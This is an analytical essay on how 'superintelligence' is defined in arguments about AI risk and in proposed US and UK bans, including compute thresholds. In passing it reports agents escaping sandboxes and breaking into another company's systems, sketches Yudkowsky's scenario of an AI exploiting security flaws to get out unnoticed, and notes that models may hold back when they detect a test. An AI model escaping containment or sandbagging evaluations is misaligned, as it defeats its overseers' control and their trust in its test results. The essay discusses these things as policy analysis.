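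*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for software that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains. A pocket calculator is a savant, so the label doesn't show that a system is dangerous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) avoids starting from "superintelligence" because a machine could threaten humanity with only some of the abilities in Bostrom's definition. Fast self-copying or great social skill might be enough, even without scientific creativity. ARCHES instead uses "prepotent AI" for technology that transforms the world and that humanity can't stop once it is deployed. This threat definition covers even narrow systems if they are powerful enough.

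"Catastrophe" has to keep one meaning as well. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes writers for using "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably. Quoted probabilities have the same problem. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports that Dario Amodei gives a 10–25% chance of AI going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years without strong regulation. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Hinton's is for a worse outcome and has a deadline and a condition attached, so their average wouldn't be the probability of either outcome.

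### Bostrom's argument, premise by premise

James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) reconstructs the argument of Bostrom's 2014 book and accuses it of changing the meaning of "intelligence" along the way. The premises about danger are, in short:

1. People will probably build a superintelligence, a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, within decades or centuries.
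2. If they do, some superintelligent agent will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, so that no power on Earth can stop it.
3. That agent will probably take most of the resources it can reach in the universe and use them for its own purposes.
4. Those purposes will probably conflict with human values.

Fodor finds three ideas of intelligence in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all human mental tasks, a single quantity of general mental power, and skill at prediction and planning. He then judges how likely each step in Bostrom's scenario is under each of them.

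| Step | All human mental tasks | A single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine improves very quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It gains every "superpower", such as hacking and manipulating people | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has an absurd goal, such as making paperclips | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| It never changes its goal | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

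No single meaning of superintelligence makes every step of the argument likely. If Fodor is right, the argument seems plausible only because Bostrom switches between meanings. We can test this by keeping one meaning, the ability to do all human mental tasks, and checking which premises still hold.

Premise 1 uses that meaning already, because it contains the definition.

The trouble starts with the usual support for premise 2, which begins, as Good's argument does, with a machine that is better than people at designing AI. Bostrom then treats intelligence as a single quantity that grows in proportion to itself, but a list of separate abilities is not a single quantity. A commenter on Fodor's essay replied that separate abilities can reinforce each other. Suppose a machine scores 100 at writing AI software and 100 at designing chips, and each score rises every round by a tenth of the other.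 After ten rounds both scores are about 259, without intelligence being treated as a single quantity. Fodor answered that abilities could equally well hold each other back or have no connection. For example, being good at chess may not help anyone write a better chess program.

Both are right about what could happen, so the meaning need not shift, but we have to study AI research to establish whether the growth would happen. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) adds that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities used to improve intelligence. A machine better than us in virtually all domains should have those abilities, along with many that are irrelevant to an explosion, such as a gift for poetry.

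Premise 2 also moves from "a superintelligence" to "some superintelligent agent". System C would satisfy premise 1 without being an agent. Because premise 2 explicitly includes the prediction that an agent will appear, this change isn't equivocation, but anyone who defends the premise has to defend that prediction too. Premise 3 adds no new idea of intelligence. It depends on whether the agent would want more resources, which is the question about instrumental goals.

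On premise 4, Fodor argues, much as Müller and Cannon do, that a machine with every human mental ability would be very unlikely to keep a goal like making paperclips. Another commenter pointed out that the broad meaning covers abilities and not motives, and that some sociopaths are good at nearly everything people do. Fodor conceded that the machine might still end up with goals opposed to human values, though not such narrow ones. Premise 4 doesn't mention paperclips, so his concession makes the premise compatible with the broad meaning, but doesn't make it likely.

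Bostrom's argument can therefore keep one meaning, though some of his support for it does not. Häggström also keeps one meaning, but his is skill at reaching goals. That meaning makes premise 4 easier to defend and premise 2 harder, if Fodor is right that skill at planning would not by itself bring the ability to hack computers and manipulate people.

Even if "superintelligence" keeps one meaning throughout, four probable premises don't guarantee a probable conclusion. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

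### "God AI" and the harms of today

Some sceptics change the meaning in the other direction. According to TechRadar, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that no researcher has any reasonable ability to build "god AI", which would fully understand human language, molecular structures, protein sequences and physics. Windows Central quotes him as expecting it someday, but on "biblical scales" of time. He also said that exaggerated fear of AI had done a lot of harm.

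If that is an argument against worrying about AI, it goes like this:

1. God AI is very far off.
2. Only god AI would be dangerous.
3. So nobody needs to worry about AI for a long time.

Huang is probably right about the first step. No human expert fully understands physics, so a machine could beat tens of thousands of experts at virtually everything and still not be god AI. But the conclusion is about all AI, so it needs an unstated second step, that only god AI is dangerous. Without that step, the argument shifts from god AI to AI in general. The step is false unless "dangerous" means only "able to end the world", because the Hugging Face agents did real harm and were nowhere near godlike. Huang may have meant only that an all-powerful machine isn't imminent. That reading involves no mistake, but it doesn't offer any reassurance about less powerful machines.

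The White House adviser David Sacks made a more careful argument in August 2025, reproduced in the blog post *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He said that "doomer narratives" had predicted a leading model that would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, kept overtaking each other and were developing different specialities. This was fair evidence against that forecast, and "superintelligence" keeps one meaning throughout the argument. The meaning shifts when people use the same evidence to play down nearer harms. Fortune (2025) presented competition between models as one of Sacks's reasons for thinking AI's economic impact was fine. But several equally good models can replace an office worker as well as one godlike model can, and competition may make them cheaper.

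Scepticism about superintelligence doesn't have to involve this shift. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that Yann LeCun blames recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents. That explanation could be right however far away superintelligence is, but it offers limited comfort because the same companies will build the sandboxes for more capable agents. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* doubts that "superintelligence" has a settled meaning, yet warns that an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can do major harm. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* similarly expresses more concern about limited systems pursuing narrow objectives than about the smartest ones.

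### Hard to imagine is not improbable

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he asks how one can "constructively define" something that, by hypothesis, we can't now conceive of. He calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder.

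Fearon is right that "vastly" sets no clear standard. But one can define a result without being able to imagine how anyone would achieve it. A chess beginner can't imagine how a grandmaster will win, but knows what checkmate is. Genewein and colleagues' definition does this by comparing what the machine achieves with what the experts achieve.

Fearon's more serious complaint is about what he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Someone might worry that AI could take over a country's nuclear command system. If told that the country can disconnect the system from outside networks, they might reply that the AI could brainwash the officers. Someone else might worry that AI could invent a perfect missile defence, and answer the objection that an enemy could smuggle bombs in by saying that the AI might detect all the smuggling. If people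 can assume that AI has any ability that physics allows, there are infinitely many threats and no defence against them.

He therefore suggests starting with what a superintelligence could not do. If a general chooses between two attack routes by tossing a coin in private, no machine can know the choice in advance, because it cannot get the information it would need. Building a brilliantly designed weapon also takes factories and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. These limits are loose, but they stop people from crediting the machine with a new power whenever their argument needs one.

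Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that Fearon "seems to" discount the threat because superintelligence is hard to conceive of. They reply that being hard to conceive of doesn't make a threat improbable. Before modern medicine, viruses were hard to conceive of, but biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

The reply is correct as a general point, but Fearon didn't quite make the claim it answers. He argues in his chapter that AI is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, and says he has no considered view on AI agents as a threat in their own right. He deliberately uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, because he wants his conclusion to hold for all of them. That avoids equivocation, provided the argument does work for superintelligence.

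The example of viruses also shows that evidence of a danger can take the place of a clear conception of it. In 1700 nobody knew what a virus was, but people knew that smallpox killed and that it spread from the sick to the healthy. Someone who warned of an invisible plague that had never made anyone ill would have lacked such evidence, and the plague would have resembled viruses only in being hard to conceive.

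Rendall and colleagues come closer to changing the meaning of "superintelligence" partway through the argument when they suggest that asking whether one could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison assumes a gap as large as the one between gorillas and humans. The expert survey they cite gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, which doesn't imply a gap that large. They do state a separate reason to expect one, the possibility of an intelligence explosion, but the final probability of catastrophe should account for the uncertainty of that step.

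### What a small or unknown probability justifies

*P(doom)* usually means someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that nobody has a standard method for calculating it, so each figure reflects a personal judgement. A probability can be unknown without being small, and even a small one may justify action. According to New Humanist, LeCun thinks doom from AI is less likely than an asteroid disaster, but governments pay for telescopes to look for asteroids.

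Expected-value reasoning multiplies the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it is. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a 9% chance of it amounts to 720 million expected deaths. The mistaken 54% would make that 4.3 billion, so using "superintelligence" in two senses also distorts the policy based on the estimate. Even a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model in which a benevolent planner weighs economic growth against extinction. The planner would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption every year to avoid some very small risks.

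Whether a measure is worth taking depends on how much it would reduce the risk and what it would cost. If each life is valued at $1 million, the world's 8 billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion. A measure that would cut the risk by a tenth is then worth $10 billion if p(doom), the chance of catastrophe, is above 1 in 80,000, and worth $10 trillion if it is above 1 in 80. Nobody can calculate p(doom), but it is much easier to judge whether it is above 1 in 80,000 than to estimate it.

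But this reasoning can seem to justify anything. For example, a stranger might threaten to kill a quadrillion people in another universe unless you hand over ten dollars. If you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real, you should expect a thousand deaths from refusing. If you lower the probability, the stranger can raise the number of victims. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. It is the clearest case of the arbitrary-threat objection that anyone who can define a large enough disaster could demand that we act on it.

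*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) sets three conditions for taking such a calculation seriously: a confident lower limit on the probability, an upper limit on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses whose probability times impact is as large or larger. The stranger fails all three. An argument about superintelligence can meet the condition on impact by counting only people alive today. Bostrom's premise 3 puts most of the reachable universe at stake, which makes that condition much harder to meet, and the case for caution doesn't need the premise.

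Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible the claim sounds, since AI might design vaccines or help to deflect an asteroid. Such good outcomes belong in the calculation, but AI can save humanity only from something that would otherwise destroy it. If all other dangers together carried a 1% risk of extinction and AI removed every one, it would save us in 1% of futures, which doesn't offset a 9% risk of extinction from AI itself. Curing diseases and ending poverty would be further benefits, though a delay would postpone most of these rather than prevent them.

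Rendall and colleagues appeal to precaution instead of a calculation. They argue that the possible harm is so great that it would be foolish to ignore the danger, even if one thinks it is probably unfounded. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much we should do. Drastic measures have dangers too. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. Fearon points out that if AI could do anything physics allows, the only rational response would be to destroy all AI research immediately, by force if necessary. If we took precautions against every imaginable disaster, we could neither build AI nor go to war to stop it.

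Measures that impose little burden are easier to justify. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that extinction is far from an expert consensus, but still calls for outside audits, disclosure of dangerous capabilities and better defences for critical infrastructure. Many of these measures would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were zero.

### Telling superintelligence from an invented threat

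We could define a "worldstorm" as a thunderstorm that kills everyone on Earth. The definition is clear and the harm would be extreme, but nobody should spend money guarding against one. Storms are not getting steadily closer to that scale, no company is trying to make a worldstorm, and no known weather process could produce one.

Superintelligence defined by capability differs on each of these points. Machines already beat experts in many fields, researchers can measure how fast they improve, and large companies are spending heavily to take them further. This evidence comes from outside the definition and puts a lower limit on the probability that someone will build such a machine.

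There is less evidence that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but some of the claims can be tested. In the podcast debates that Koçak and colleagues analysed, the investor Marc Andreessen objected that claims about existential risk have no testable content. Yudkowsky, however, had described a fairly specific sequence in which companies train AI on computers connected to the internet, and an AI that understands its surroundings and can find security flaws uses them to get out. He predicted that it would not ask people for help, because asking is slow and might alert them. Such an event might never have happened, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate did break into another company's systems.

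That supports the early part of Yudkowsky's sequence, but the later part, in which the machine defeats everyone who tries to stop it, has had no comparable test. LeCun's leaky sandboxes might also explain the evidence instead. If poor containment is the main problem, better sandboxes should end most such incidents even as models become more capable. The estimate of the danger should rise if capable agents keep finding new ways out of well-built sandboxes. The Korea Times notes that newer models often do better than older ones on safety tests, which is a reason to lower the estimate, provided that they behave as well when they don't detect a test.

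## Laws that have to define superintelligence before it exists

A criminal law that uses "superintelligence" in two senses may send the wrong person to prison, a more serious result than misleading an essay's readers. Lawmakers also have to choose their wording before a machine exists to test it on.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). That month Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons, and President Trump signed an order that gives the name "Super Intelligence" to everything federal law calls AI. Neither American bill has become law, according to The Standard, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

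### One American bill, several wordings

Sanders and Casar published a summary of their bill on 3 September, three weeks before they introduced it. The version it described covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and AI that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what most writers mean by AGI, so this version would have banned AGI, which it called superintelligence.

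By 23 September the wording was narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the text they introduced.

| Version | Comparison with humans | Power to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
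| Sponsors' release, 23 September | Exceeds humans across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
| Introduced bill, as Stan reports it | Beats humans in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

In every version, a system qualifies if it meets either of two conditions: a capability definition, which compares it with humans, or a threat definition, based on its power to do harm.

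The comparison is now harder to meet, because a machine has to be better than people, not just equal to them, and in most domains, not just many. But none of these wordings specifies which people. The leading models of 2026 may already qualify if the comparison is with a typical adult, since they write software, translate and prove theorems far better than most of us, but none qualifies if it is with the best person in each domain. American courts generally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so they would probably apply the harder test.

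The phrase "domains or tasks" is also loose, because a machine can beat people at most tasks without leading in most domains. Suppose there are ten domains with a hundred tasks each, and a machine beats people at every task in four domains and at forty tasks in each of the other six. A definition that accepts either count would class this machine as a superintelligence because it wins 640 of the 1,000 tasks, even though it leads in only four domains.

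The threat condition became narrower in one respect. The first summary referred to "undermining" the government, which could cover a network of fake accounts that damaged trust in an election. The later release mentions only overthrowing the government.

Casar gave a different definition on the radio in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), comparing superintelligent AI to a superweapon that is smarter than humans, impossible to control, able to defy orders to shut down and possibly able to develop nuclear weapons. He joined these properties with "and", but the bill joins its conditions with "or", so meeting one is enough. The bill would therefore ban System C, which only answers questions and is nothing like his superweapon. Sen. Bernie Sanders, in a statement from his office, similarly described the target as systems "that humanity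 cannot fully control". The bill's comparison with humans doesn't mention control, so the bill would also ban a machine that people controlled perfectly.

There may be a good reason to ban both AI superweapons and AI that is only better than humans at finding information, since nobody knows how to prove in advance that either would stay under control. But someone who supports banning the first hasn't necessarily agreed to ban the second. Casar cited a poll by the think tank Data for Progress in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence. The figure is less useful because we don't know which kind of machine they had in mind.

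### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

The American bill would also ban systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The definition, quoted by Del Schlangen in Reason in November 2026, covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and deployment would include use only inside the company that built the system.

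The listed traits include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to bypass restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

The bill has two definitions of superintelligence, and a trait counts if it is a step towards either one. Automated research could plausibly produce a machine that beats people in most domains. Skill at designing viruses would not, but it would bring a machine closer to being able to destroy humanity.

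Some of the traits could cover modest programs, depending on how courts read them. A good poker program bluffs, which is a way of deceiving humans. In 2019 one called Pluribus beat leading professionals after training on about $150 worth of computing. A spam filter that retrains itself on new messages arguably modifies its own functions.

How much the definition covers also depends on whether the six traits are the complete list or only examples. If they are examples, the definition covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which would include the ability to read. If the list is complete, the words "could lead to" matter much less.

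Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw today's leading models. He relies on the sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces. According to the release, current models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list.

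Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. That doesn't answer Schlangen's objection, which was only about the leading models. The sponsors could accept the objection, since they think those models are already dangerous. But then much of the bill's immediate effect would be to ban existing products, which a voter would not guess from its title.

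They could also argue about the word "automate". In the release, Casar described the target as AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". People still direct the work at AI companies, so on this reading current models do not automate research. The remaining question is whether the models "greatly accelerate" it. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, but the bill would need to set a number for "greatly" before that estimate could settle the question.

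According to Common Dreams, Casar said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, but Schlangen found that the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" on self-improvement alone, which might attract Republicans. A milder proposal already has support from both parties. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides's office, describes a law that would monitor how well leading systems can do AI research on their own. A monitoring law can use a vaguer definition than a ban can, because a company that misjudges a borderline case has to file an extra report rather than face a prison sentence.

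### A narrow British definition and a broad offence

ControlAI's May draft of the British bill defines superintelligence only by whether a machine can defeat or get round the British authorities and seriously damage the country's security, so it doesn't have to specify which humans the machine must beat.

The word "can" makes the definition ambiguous. A model on a sealed computer with no network connection cannot damage anyone, but it could if somebody copied it out. If "can" refers to the machine's present circumstances, a dangerous model is legal while it is contained and becomes illegal only when it escapes, which is too late. If "can" refers to what the machine could do in any circumstances, the definition covers much more, including the army's own swarm of adaptive drones, which could defeat British soldiers if someone used it against them. The prohibition binds the Crown, so the Ministry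 of Defence would not be automatically exempt.

The offences in ControlAI's draft are much broader than the definition, because they also cover "precursor skills". The Secretary of State, the minister in charge, must list four of these:

- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into serious harm;
- acquiring money;
- developing high-risk technology, such as weapons.

A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", but under the draft a system still acts independently if the people involved only supply resources or access, or carry out its directions. System C could therefore have the hacking skill without connecting to a network itself, because a user could type in the commands it dictated.

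It would be a crime to work intentionally on activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Facilitating includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase. It would be no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or was a sideline to other research.

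Read literally, this could make criminals of people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. A security company that trains a model to find flaws in its clients' networks, so the clients can fix them, is improving the skill of breaking in. A hedge fund that improves a self-learning trading program is improving the skill of acquiring money, and giving the program capital doesn't make it less "independent". Prosecutors may never bring such cases, and the minister's regulations could describe the skills more narrowly, but the people at risk of a life sentence would be relying on both.

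The draft also makes recklessness a crime, and the prosecution's case could run as follows:

1. The defendant's work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill.
2. The court therefore presumes a substantial risk that the work could develop, or facilitate the development of, a superintelligence.
3. The defendant did not properly consider that risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped.

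The presumption in step 2 takes a side in the argument about feasibility. A defendant might believe, perhaps correctly, that a better hacking tool is nowhere near able to overpower a state, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence would rebut the presumption. Parliament can decide who bears the burden of proof, but its decision isn't evidence that the risk is real.

Failing to take the precautions that the minister prescribes would also count as reckless, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A court must consider extra precautions, but only those meant to prevent the development of superintelligence. Precautions meant to manage its risks, such as an excellent sandbox, would not count on this point.

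The draft treats automated AI research separately, as a "precursor accelerant", with the same penalties. Research falls into this category when an AI system sets or materially influences its direction and no person has specified or approved that direction before each material stage. For precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such rule for automated research. This leaves a large gap, because a manager could apparently keep research out of the category by approving every stage without reading anything.

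ControlAI's separate kill-switch amendment defines superintelligence more narrowly, partly because it also requires that a system be able to escape human oversight. A kill switch would be most useful before a system met that definition, because a system that can escape oversight may also be able to evade the switch.

### An order that renames all AI

The White House (2026) published Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September. It renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as Trump had announced at the United Nations a week earlier. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* quotes the definition, which covers everything that an existing federal statute calls artificial intelligence, namely any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives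 that people have set.

A film recommendation service is therefore "Super Intelligence". Superintelligence in this sense can be built, and people have used it for decades without a catastrophe. Neither fact is evidence about superintelligence in any other sense.

The order applies to websites, letters, reports and policy documents but doesn't require agencies to revise old regulations, contracts or grants, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition that Congress could enact. The proposal had to address whether to modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI.

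If Congress enacted the order's definition and the Sanders-Casar bill as well, federal law would encourage "Super Intelligence" and ban "artificial superintelligence". Courts could cope, because a judge applies the definition in the statute at issue. Ordinary readers would have a harder time. (The bill's proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence, renamed in the same spirit, would be a Department of Super Intelligence with a duty to ban superintelligence.)

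### The four systems in court

System A is superhuman in one field, B beats experts in many fields but fails at some easy tasks, C answers questions and never acts, and D can disable a state's defences without being broadly intelligent.

| Test | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US summary of 3 September | No | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it targets the US |
| US bill: comparison with humans | No | If it leads in most domains or tasks | Yes | No |
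| US bill: power over humanity | No | Probably not | Only if advice counts as carrying out a plan | Unclear |
| US bill: precursor traits | Depends on its field | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| UK draft: superintelligence | Not usually | Unclear | Only if advice counts as causing damage | Yes, if it can disable British defences |
| UK draft: precursor skills | Depends on its field | Probably | Probably | Yes |
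| UK kill-switch amendment | No | Probably not | No | Only if it can also escape oversight |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

System D fits the American bill poorly, although it is the most dangerous of the four. It isn't better than people in most domains, and leaving one country defenceless doesn't amount to disempowering humanity. Prosecutors could argue that it enables somebody to overthrow the federal government, but it would be much easier to use its ability to hack, which counts as a precursor trait. They would then be treating a system that is already a weapon as an early sign of something else.

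The precursor rules cover System A in some fields and not in others. A program that only plays Go should be legal under both bills. One that designs proteins might help someone design a toxin, but the same ability might help someone design a treatment. AlphaFold has been very useful to biologists, so a rule that made its successors illegal would be a real loss.

The bills also leave open what counts as one system. Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working together. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a legal model. No single copy would outperform people in most domains, but the group might. The company has broken no ban on superintelligence if each copy counts as a separate system. But if the group counts as one system, a customer could make a legal product illegal just by renting more computers.

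### Testing for an ability that nobody has seen

Testers can't let a machine try to destroy humanity, so they have to infer whether it could from other tests, such as whether it breaks into a simulated network or answers questions about weapons. If it fails those tests, it may lack the ability, the testers may have given it the wrong task, or it may have recognised that it was being tested and held back.

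The comparison with humans is safer to test but takes much more work. Somebody has to list the domains, collect human scores in each, and decide how to handle fields such as diplomacy, where results may not be clear for years.

Timing makes this worse, because both bills ban the development of superintelligence, but a company can't test a model before it has trained at least part of it. If a company finishes training and then discovers that its model can help design a biological weapon, it already possesses a banned system under the American bill. The criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so a company might be tempted not to test for such abilities and to claim ignorance afterwards. The British draft is better on this point, because failing to give the risk due consideration can count as recklessness, and the court has to consider whether the defendant ignored warnings or test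 results.

Under Sanders and Casar's summary, the new American agency would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. If that means a program that is better than people at most tasks, officials could check that the company had deleted the files. But if it means a machine that can overthrow the federal government, the government might be unable to destroy it, so a ban has to work before any machine meets the definition.

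An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, proposed a federal testing programme to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. The text on Congress.wiki lists these as separate possibilities, so testers could confirm one and rule out another. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, any system with the power to destroy humanity counts as a superintelligence.

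If nobody can test for the banned ability in time, the law needs a measurable proxy for it. Nuclear inspectors have a good one in the weight of uranium. They treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. They can weigh the uranium before anyone builds a bomb, and physics links the weight to the danger. Nobody knows which quantity to measure for superintelligence, or how much of it would be too much.

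### Counting operations

The most popular candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The House bill, according to The Standard, generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning such a system, or deploying one not yet released, until the new department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

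This threshold applies to the pause, not the permanent ban, and it covers much less capable systems than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Outside estimates are that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold of 10^25 operations, but only to presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties.

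Compute has two advantages as a proxy. A company can estimate it before training starts, so it knows in advance whether it will break the law. Large training runs also need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. The British draft would require the minister to list compute as a precursor resource, and government-designated suppliers to keep a register of who gets how much. It sets no fixed limit on computing operations.

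In November 2025, Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. A numerical limit is easier for countries to share than ControlAI's definition, which covers only threats to the United Kingdom. If France adopted that definition but replaced "United Kingdom" with "France", the two laws could ban different machines.

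But the same number of operations produces more ability each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient annually. At that rate, a level of ability that takes C operations today would take about C/3^t after *t* years. The table applies this rate to a level of ability that takes 10^25 operations in 2026, assuming 1,000 H100 chips that each perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

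| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 289 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 96 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 32 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 11 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.6 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.2 days |

After a little over two years, a model as capable as one now at the American threshold could be trained within the treaty's ceiling. After a little over six, the compute needed would fall below 10^22, and the model would escape the treaty's monitoring too. Banning the same level of ability would mean cutting the limit by two-thirds every year, and before long the limit would apply to computers that a university department could afford.

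The American bill partly addresses this by having the new secretary adjust the threshold every year. The treaty would go further by prohibiting research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. That would close the gap, but the ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors can count chips, while a better algorithm may begin as an idea on a whiteboard. The threefold rate might also fall if the large training runs stopped, because researchers find many improvements by experimenting at scale, and some of the gains may not carry over to small models.

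A limit on training compute misses some capable systems even if it is kept up to date. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow used about 10,000 agents running an existing model, but the bill's threshold counts only operations used in training. System D might be a small, specialised model trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. A law could combine a compute limit with tests for dangerous skills, as both bills do to some extent. The limit would catch large systems with unknown abilities, and the tests might catch a small one like D if somebody thought to test it.

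### Vague crimes and the embryo rule

The American bill's sponsors compare its maximum sentence of 20 years to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Someone who enriches uranium for a bomb knows what he is making, but an engineer who improves a model's memory may not know whether the result "could lead to" superintelligence, and experts would disagree about it at the trial.

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, for vagueness, the part of a sentencing law that extended a short list of crimes to any other crime involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to apply those words to an imagined typical version of the crime. The Court added that a law may require courts to judge how risky a defendant's actual conduct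 was.

That distinction is useful here because deciding whether a trait could lead to a machine that nobody has built takes much more imagination than deciding whether a particular model helped testers design a nerve agent, which is a question about something that happened. If a court found the general phrase too vague, some of the specific traits might survive without it.

Defenders of a ban can reply that many laws set standards without exact tests. British drivers can go to prison for driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, though Parliament has never listed every way to do that. But jurors can apply that standard because they have seen a lot of driving. To judge whether work on superintelligence was careful, they would have to depend on experts, who disagree about whether the danger exists.

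The definition also affects how long a ban should last. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a new AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Under a capability definition, a permanent ban would forbid a machine even after scientists had shown it was safe. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition avoids this problem because it includes conditions for lifting the ban. A permanent ban is easier to defend under a threat definition, since few people will ever want a private company to own something that can overthrow the government.

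When members of the House of Lords asked about a moratorium on superintelligence, ministers pointed to the unsettled definition. A precedent raised in the Lords suggests that Parliament can legislate before people agree on one. In 1984 a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists be allowed to keep human embryos alive for research for no more than 14 days, around the time when the first trace of the body's axis appears. People disagreed deeply about when an embryo acquires the moral status of a person, and the committee didn't try to settle that question. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, when nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for nearly that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

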